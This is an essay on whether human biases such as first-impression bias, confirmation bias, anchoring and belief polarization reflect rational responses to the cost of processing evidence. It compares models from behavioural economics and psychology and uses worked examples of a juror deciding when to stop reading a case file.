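Rabin and Schrag's best evidence comes from a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, in which 70 students judged a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some saw her in a well-off neighbourhood and learned that her parents were graduates with white-collar jobs. Others saw her in a poor neighbourhood and learned that her parents had blue-collar jobs. Half of each group then estimated her reading level, and the other half did so after watching a video of her answering questions with mixed success.

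| | Well-off background | Poor background |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see her answer questions | 4.29 | 3.90 |
| Saw her answer questions | 4.67 | 3.71 |

The figures are school grade levels, and watching the same video more than doubled the gap. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students held opposing views before the study, so they may always have interpreted such evidence differently, whereas Darley and Gross's two groups differed only in what the researchers had shown them. Inattention doesn't explain the result well either, since students who ignored the video should have given the same estimates as those who never saw it. But students may have been reluctant to judge a child by her neighbourhood until they had seen her work, in which case the video could have widened the gap without anyone misreading it.

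A stopping threshold also poorly explains the results of an experiment by Bruner and Potter. About 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started with a light blur. A calibrated viewer wouldn't be confident enough to stop looking after a guess based on a severe blur.

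Rabin and Schrag also cite a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which monetary stakes did not reduce overconfidence. The effort of processing information might lead someone to skim a document and fill in the rest from what they expect, but it wouldn't explain why they then trust their reading as much as if they had read every line.

### Testing what one expects to find

Some apparent confirmation bias comes from a useful rule of thumb. People often test a hypothesis by looking where it predicts a positive result. Klayman and Ha (1987) called this the positive test strategy and argued that it can be sensible.

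Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, and an auditor has a theory that picks out 20 suspects, 10 of which are guilty. She has a 50% chance of finding a mistake in her theory if she investigates a suspect, but only about a 1% chance if she investigates one of the other 980 companies, 10 of which are guilty. On average, finding a mistake would take about two investigations among the suspects and about 89 among the rest. Checking the suspects is therefore the quickest way to find out that the theory is wrong, even though it looks like a search for confirmation.

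The strategy fails when a hypothesis is too narrow. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they try other sets of three to discover it. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Every answer to such tests will be yes, so they will never discover their mistake.

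Positive tests can also provide very weak evidence. Suppose an interviewer suspects that a candidate is shy and asks whether parties are sometimes tiring. If 90% of shy people and 80% of outgoing people would say yes, a yes should raise her estimate of the probability that the candidate is shy only from 50% to 53%. She isn't biased if she realizes this. Rabin and Schrag think people usually don't appreciate how little they learn from such answers.

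This explanation predicts that how a question is framed should affect what people look for. Suppose two jurors have the same beliefs and find the file equally hard to read. The one checking whether the defendant is guilty should look for papers they would expect to find if he were guilty, and the one checking whether he is innocent should look for papers they would expect to find if he were innocent.

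### Adjusting a first guess

Effort can also affect how people use evidence they have already taken in. In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues proposed that anchoring is resource-rational, meaning that it results from making the best use of limited time and computing power. On their account, people start from an initial guess and improve it in steps. The early steps remove most of the error, but every step takes time, so it can be sensible to stop while the estimate is still too close to the initial guess.

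For example, suppose someone's first guess is 80 points too high and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If the effort of an adjustment is as bad for her as 4 points of error, she should make four adjustments and stop 5 points too high. If it is as bad as 12 points, she should make only two and stop 20 points too high. Someone who started 80 points too low would stop the same distance below the right answer.

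The model predicts more anchoring when time is more costly and less when errors are more costly. Lieder and colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments on numerical estimates. But two results reported earlier count against the model. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier could not confirm that time pressure strengthens anchoring, and Enke and colleagues found that a bonus 100 times larger did not reduce it. Costs may affect how far people adjust when they know how to improve an estimate, but not when they don't know whether to raise or lower it.

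### Forgetting why one trusts a source

In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) focus on the demands that Bayesian reasoning places on memory. When a newspaper reports that a defendant is guilty, a juror should update her beliefs about both the defendant and the newspaper. She should also remember that these beliefs are now linked, because if the defendant turns out to be innocent, she should trust the newspaper less.

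Keeping track of every such link soon becomes impossible. A complete set of beliefs about 300 yes-or-no questions would need a probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of answers. Treating the questions as independent reduces this to 600 probabilities. In the BIASR model, people update both beliefs correctly after each report but then forget the link between them.

Suppose a reliable newspaper is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, and jurors think each newspaper is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. One newspaper publishes three reports that the defendant is guilty, and then another publishes three that the defendant is innocent. Pilgrim and colleagues use these figures in their simulations. With them, three jurors would end up as follows.

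| Starting belief in guilt | Final belief if she remembers the links | Final belief if she forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |

Forgetting the links produces both first-impression bias and polarization, even though all three jurors start with the same trust in each newspaper. Forgetting also makes the newspaper that agrees with a juror seem much more informative to her than the other, so she will prefer to read it.

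The model predicts less bias when people consider all the evidence together. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a mock election that Redlawsk ran in 2002. Participants who formed opinions as they went along liked their favourite candidate more after reading something negative. Those he had encouraged to remember the information liked the candidate less. But he had also told the second group they would have to justify their choice, which could have made them more careful. To reproduce the first group's reaction, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to assume that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right.

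Hogarth and Einhorn's review also conflicts with BIASR's prediction that earlier evidence will have more influence. The review found that later evidence usually had more influence when people gave a judgment after every item. But many of those tasks may have given people no reason to doubt a source, in which case the model wouldn't apply.

### Paying to change one's mind

In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) attach the cost to the change of belief itself. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to calculate how far one set of probabilities is from another. Moving a belief from 50% to 90% costs about four and a half times as much as moving it from 50% to 70%.

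Averaged over all possible findings, this divergence equals the expected fall in entropy, the usual cost in rational inattention. The difference is when people pay. In rational inattention, a person pays for a signal before knowing what it will reveal, then updates correctly. Hyland and Albarracin's person has already seen the evidence and limits how far to move. They also allow for a preference about what to believe. With two hypotheses, the best new belief in the version they simulate is

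new log odds = old log odds + (*α* × log likelihood ratio + *u*) / *λ*

Here *λ* is the cost of changing one's mind, *α* is the importance of fitting the evidence, and *u* is the strength of the wish to believe the first hypothesis.

With *α* = 1 and *λ* = 2, a signal that is right 70% of the time moves a person without a wish from 50% to only 60%. This person is underconfident, unlike Rabin and Schrag's reader. The formula adds up the signals, so their order makes no difference, and the cognitive cost alone produces no first-impression bias.

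In this model, people's wishes cause polarization and the cost reduces it. Suppose two people start at 50%, see evidence that favours neither side, and have opposite wishes of strength 1. They end at 73% and 27% if *λ* is 1, and at 56% and 44% if *λ* is 4. In Halpern and Pass's model, by contrast, the cost causes polarization.

Hyland and Albarracin recommend presenting evidence in small steps, so that no single change of mind takes too much mental effort. Their formula doesn't support this advice if people apply it again at each step. It adds *u*/*λ* every time, so splitting one report into ten would move a person ten times as far towards what they want to believe, without adding any evidence. Hyland and Albarracin acknowledge that their model does not yet include time, and they have tested it only in simulations.

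### Weak signals and strong signals

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports a pattern that all these explanations must account for. Five hundred people saw a card from one of two equally likely decks, which contained different proportions of diamonds and spades, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The curve that the researchers fitted to the answers implies the following weights, where 1 means the correct change in log odds.

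| Correct confidence after one card | Confidence on the fitted curve | Weight on the card |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to more reliable ones. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but those with a single card or ball of this kind had never used signals that were right less than 60% of the time. Basketball fans showed the same pattern when they estimated a team's chance of winning. They reacted too much to a basket in the first quarter, when it reveals little about the result, and too little to one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and, in general, too little when it was near.

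Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat its strength as closer to typical than it is. One possible reason for this imprecision is limited attention, since someone who considers only some features of a signal can't judge its strength exactly. As this explanation predicts, the pattern was stronger among people whose answers were less consistent or who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

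A fixed cost of reading can't produce both errors. People who skip the card don't change their beliefs, and people who read it change them correctly, so the average reaction should be too small at every strength. The reaction should also be smallest for weak cards, which are the least worth reading. Hyland and Albarracin's formula without a wish gives every signal the same weight, *α*/*λ*, so it produces either overreaction or underreaction at every strength. Rabin and Schrag's reader and the BIASR juror respond correctly to a single card when they start undecided. Motives don't explain the errors either, since people had no reason to prefer one deck.

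Anchoring can produce both errors only if people start from the strength of a typical signal and adjust too little. If they start from their earlier belief of 50%, adjusting too little always leads to underreaction. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes something close to the first version, in which people begin with an expectation based on experience and adjust it only to the extent that they attend to the signal's features.

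How people react to information depends on more than signal strength. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also combines limited attention with imprecise processing, and predicts overreaction when the environment is complex or signals are noisy. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021) finds that people given the same information underreact when judging the underlying state but overreact when forecasting future outcomes. The paper attributes most of the gap to people using different rules of thumb for the two tasks.

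Misjudging the strength of evidence also affects how much of it people gather. In Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's working paper (2023), participants could buy up to three cards before guessing. When a card was right 55% of the time or less, the best choice was to buy none, but most people bought at least one. When it was right 73% of the time, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity could explain some of the extra purchases of weak cards, but not why people bought too few strong ones.

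### How the explanations compare

The explanations in this table can all be true of the same person. For example, a juror could stop reading early, misread some of what she has read and hope for a particular verdict.

| Explanation | First-impression bias | Confirmation bias | Belief polarization | Distinct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cost | People stop before the later evidence | A like-minded source can be the most useful one to consult | People stop at different points | People are calibrated, and easier reading or higher stakes reduce early stopping |
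| Bayesian updating without costs | Order has no effect on the final belief | People learn to trust sources that agree with them | People disagree about a third matter | Polarization remains after everyone reads everything, but disappears if they agree on the third matter |
| Motivated reasoning | People hold on to a pleasant first view | People avoid unwelcome news | People want opposite answers | People may refuse a free, short summary, and changing what they want changes what they believe |
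| Misreading | Early evidence determines which later evidence people misread | People take contrary evidence as support | People misread in opposite directions | People are overconfident on average, and more evidence may not correct them |
| Forgetting links between beliefs | An early view affects trust in later sources | Agreeing sources seem too informative | People polarize even with the same initial trust in sources | Bias shrinks when people consider all the evidence together |

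## Whether skipping evidence is rational

Halpern and colleagues describe first-impression bias and belief polarization as "the outcomes of quite rational decisions". This is a stronger claim than saying that processing costs cause these biases, because the effort of reading could also make someone stop at a foolish point. Defending it requires explaining how a person with limited time finds a good place to stop, and showing that researchers haven't just picked costs that fit the behaviour. Even then, a sensible decision to stop reading might not make the resulting belief reasonable.

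### Deciding how to decide

The reader in the guessing game does best by stopping once one side leads by three signals. Finding that number took a formula and a table, and the effort of using them isn't included in the game. Savage noticed this problem in 1954. He considered treating calculation as another act a person must choose whether to perform, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

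Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), sets out the regress as a series of problems. For a juror, it would begin like this:

1. Which verdict is right?
2. How much should she read before choosing a verdict?
3. How long should she spend working out how much to read?

Each problem includes the effort of solving the one before it, but not the effort of solving itself. Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve the first problem perfectly should be able to solve the second, which is often harder. He suggests that economists study the first two problems and ignore the rest, but admits that convenience may be the only reason to stop there.

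In the guessing game, ignoring the third problem usually does little harm. At a cost of 0.02 per signal, a reader who stops at a lead of two or four could gain at most 0.023 by finding the best rule, about the cost of reading one more signal. But she can't know this unless someone has already done the calculation, and a worse rule can lose her much more, such as 0.119 if she stops after a single signal.

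Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress has an end. In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The person could also test the number, or buy a book of methods for testing it. Lipman starts with the $100 and the gamble, then adds every way of learning more about them. The person may also be unsure about those ways of learning, so Lipman adds every way of learning about them, and so on.

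Even after infinitely many rounds there can be more to add, because a new procedure could combine calculations from all the earlier rounds. Lipman proves that the process stops if it continues far enough beyond this first infinity, provided that no single calculation can reveal too much. The final list contains every way of deciding open to the person and everything they are unsure about. The person can then choose whatever looks best without going through the rounds, which only the theorist has to do.

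Lipman's proof shows that one can consistently describe a person with limited reasoning as choosing the best way to decide. But Lipman takes their impression of each option as given, so they may still choose badly. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime. Someone who knows this, and thinks the number was picked at random, would expect to gain about nine cents by testing it before choosing. Someone who thinks it is as likely to be prime as not would expect to gain $50. They should pay very different amounts for the same test, and both would be choosing optimally in Lipman's sense. So would a juror who stops reading after one document because she wrongly thinks it settles the case.

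In Halpern and Pass's model, people can also have false beliefs about how long an algorithm takes and how accurate it is. That makes the model more realistic, but the person still has to find the algorithm that looks best given those beliefs. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating the probabilities also takes computation. They suggest extending the model so that the algorithms calculate the probabilities, but the person would still have to choose among those algorithms. When Halpern and colleagues explain first-impression bias, they avoid the issue by assuming that the reader is certain how well each algorithm works.

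False beliefs also weaken the model's predictions. A juror who overrates the quality of her documents can follow the rule that is best given her beliefs and still be overconfident, so the model no longer implies that she is calibrated.

### Learning when to stop

People might not need to calculate a good stopping rule if they can learn one from experience. Conlisk thinks this works only under delicate conditions. A person must face many problems that are hard enough that the effort of thinking still matters, but similar enough that the same amount of thinking suits them all. They must also arrive at that amount. Jurors rarely meet these conditions, since most serve only a few times and seldom find out for certain whether their verdict was right.

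Evolution might also produce good rules, but wasteful habits can survive. Conlisk points out that people who shop wastefully don't die out but just have a lower standard of living.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, offers a simpler way out of the regress by treating each level of deciding as a separate question, so nobody has to solve every level at once. It may be rational not to think at the twelfth level, because thinking there would be slow and unreliable. People may also decide whether to think harder mostly by feeling, for example by rereading a page when their first answer feels wrong. Thorstad doubts that settling for "good enough" ends the regress, because a person like Simon's house seller still has to decide what counts as good enough.

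Thorstad's approach is the most convincing reply. A juror's stopping rule can be good even if she never worked out why. But we then need experiments to find out whether people's rules are good, and the results are mixed. In the experiment by Descamps and colleagues, for example, practice brought students closer to the best rule when balls were expensive, but not when they were cheap.

### Choosing costs to fit the behaviour

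We can explain almost any stopping point by assuming a suitable cost of reading. Suppose each document a juror reads points to the right verdict 70% of the time. If she stops once one verdict is ahead by two documents, we can infer that reading each document costs her between 0.028 and 0.059 of the value of a right verdict. If she stops after one document, we can infer a higher cost. Halpern and Pass deliberately leave open what their measure of complexity represents, which gives a researcher even more freedom to choose a cost that fits the behavior.

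Halpern and Pass's account of status quo bias shows how this freedom can be a problem. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people are sometimes more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. The effort of studying each alternative doesn't explain this, because a person could still study just one or two. Halpern and Pass therefore suppose that getting started also takes effort, and more of it when there are more alternatives. That is plausible, but they add this assumption to fit the finding and don't measure the effort separately.

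Conlisk makes the same complaint about economics in general, where researchers often start with an observed behavior and then choose a utility function that makes it optimal.

Psychologists have had a similar argument. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the attempt to explain thinking from rational principles alone, with little attention to how the mind works. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds this view, and that Bayesian researchers already study mental processes and compare rival models rigorously. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) extended the criticism to any theory whose proponents call people's judgments rational only after the results are known. The cost explanation is open to this criticism, since psychologists had documented first-impression bias and belief polarization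 decades before Halpern and Pass explained them.

The argument resumed when *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposed explaining thinking as the best use of limited computing power. *The importance of constraints on constraints* (Bates, Sims and Jacobs, 2020) objected that the approach doesn't restrict what may count as a limit, so explanations of different abilities often assume unrelated limits. *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argued that the approach can help choose between models that assume the same limits but can't settle what those limits are. First-impression bias, for example, can be the best response to the effort of reading in Halpern and Pass's model and to limited memory in Wilson's, so finding the bias doesn't show which limit people have.

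In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths replied that their approach is a method for understanding how people think, why they think differently and how they could improve. They don't expect people's rules of thumb to make perfect use of limited resources. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't support the claim that biased people are rational. If a researcher works out people's limits by assuming that they do the best they can, the model's good fit to their behaviour can't then be cited as evidence for that assumption.

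### What would count against the cost explanation

The explanation becomes testable if researchers fix their estimate of the cognitive cost before they see how people behave. Suppose a juror who stops reading when one side leads by two can now earn ten times as much for a right verdict. If reading takes the same effort as before, she should stop at a lead of five or six. If she still stops at two, a defender of the theory might suggest that the larger reward made reading ten times as tiring, but that kind of reply could explain any result.

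Researchers could also measure the cost of reading separately. Suppose they find that a person will read a document for 20 pence when nothing depends on it. If she can then earn £10 for a right verdict, reading a document costs her 0.02 of the prize, so she should stop at a lead of three. If she stops after one document, she is behaving as though each document cost her at least 59 pence, and the explanation fails in her case. If she also cares about being right for its own sake, she should read more.

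A broader test, suggested by Conlisk, is whether people depart further from perfect rationality when thinking takes more effort. Experiments on first-impression bias give mixed results on this test. Time pressure and fatigue increased the bias, but in Hogarth and Einhorn's review it was less common when the evidence was complex.

### A good reason to stop and a good reason to believe

Saving an afternoon gives a juror a reason to stop reading the case file, but no reason to think the defendant guilty, even if she has a good rule for when to stop. Simon tied the rationality of a decision to how it was made, calling behaviour procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On that view, a juror who reads the file sensibly reaches a rational verdict, whatever the unread pages contain.

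Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. Suppose a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food, electricity and her children's education that she hardly thinks about the long-term consequences of a loan. She borrows too much, can't repay it, and her family loses its home. She may have divided her attention as well as anyone could. Thorstad argues that her family can still blame her for taking the loan, so taking it was irrational even though her way of thinking was rational.

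That inference is open to doubt, because a reasonable risk can harm people without anyone being to blame. But Thorstad is right to judge how a person deliberated separately from what they did, because the effort of thinking affects which way of deliberating is best but not whether the loan was a good one.

The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman drew a similar distinction for beliefs. In their view, called evidentialism, what a person is justified in believing depends only on the evidence they have, and whether they should have looked for more is a practical or moral question. Kelly likewise distinguishes how long to examine an argument from how confident to be.

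Under evidentialism, the reader in the guessing game is rational because her belief fits what she has read. Suppose she reads three documents from a file of forty, all pointing to guilt, and stops when she is 92.7% confident of guilt. There is about a 7% chance that the other 37 documents would reverse her verdict, but her confidence already reflects this, and stopping saves her some effort.

A person who forgets how little they read can't defend their belief in this way. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a juror should convict only if she is more than about 91% sure of guilt. She reads two documents, both pointing to guilt, and stops. Her verdict should depend on this evidence, but it may instead depend on how she remembers it.

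| What she remembers | Her belief in guilt | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents pointed to guilt | 84.5% | Acquit |
| Most of the forty documents pointed to guilt | 99.8% | Convict |

In the second row, she has the confidence that would be justified if she had read the whole file and found that most of it favoured guilt. She made the same decision to stop reading in both cases, but she convicts only because of the false memory, and 15.5% of the people she convicts this way would be innocent.

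Some philosophers doubt that rules for belief are as separate from rules for inquiry as evidentialists claim. Jane Friedman argues that the two can conflict. Someone counting the windows of a skyscraper should ignore the people walking past, even though she could form well-supported beliefs about them. If Friedman is right, how a person should form beliefs depends partly on which questions she is trying to answer. A juror is trying to find out whether the defendant is guilty, so leaving part of the file unread could be a failure of inquiry even if her belief fits the pages she has read.

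### A juror who stops listening

A juror who stops reading saves herself effort, but the defendant bears much of the harm if she is wrong. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to her and 100 in total to everyone it affects. If reading each document takes effort equivalent to 0.02, counting everyone's interests raises the best lead at which to stop from three to nine. The extra reading would take effort equivalent to about 0.32 and prevent losses of about 7.25 from wrong verdicts. Stopping at a lead of three is therefore best only if we ignore nearly everyone the verdict affects. Halpern and Pass's framework can represent a juror who cares about these people by giving her a larger reward for being right, but she should then keep reading past a lead of three.

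Evidentialists can accept that the juror did wrong, because on their view she failed in her duty even though her belief was justified. But that duty has limits. If a judge keeps the jury sitting for nine hours and she stops following the evidence, she may still have used her attention as well as she could, like the mother with too much to think about. The defendant can still complain about the verdict, but the court's timetable may be more to blame than the juror.

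In a real trial, though, her belief may not be justified either, because the evidence doesn't arrive in random order and the prosecution usually presents its case first. Suppose a clerk puts every document favouring guilt at the top of a file of forty. If each document is right 70% of the time, an innocent defendant's file has a 99.99% chance of containing at least three documents that favour guilt. Finding three at the top is therefore almost no evidence of guilt, and a juror who started at 50% should stay there. The total number of documents favouring guilt would be much better evidence, since she should expect about 28 if the defendant is guilty and 12 if he is innocent.

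If she stops after three documents and says she is 92.7% sure, she fails even the evidentialist's test, because her evidence includes what she knows about the order of the file. If she allows for the order, she is still 50% sure and has as much reason to keep reading as when she started.
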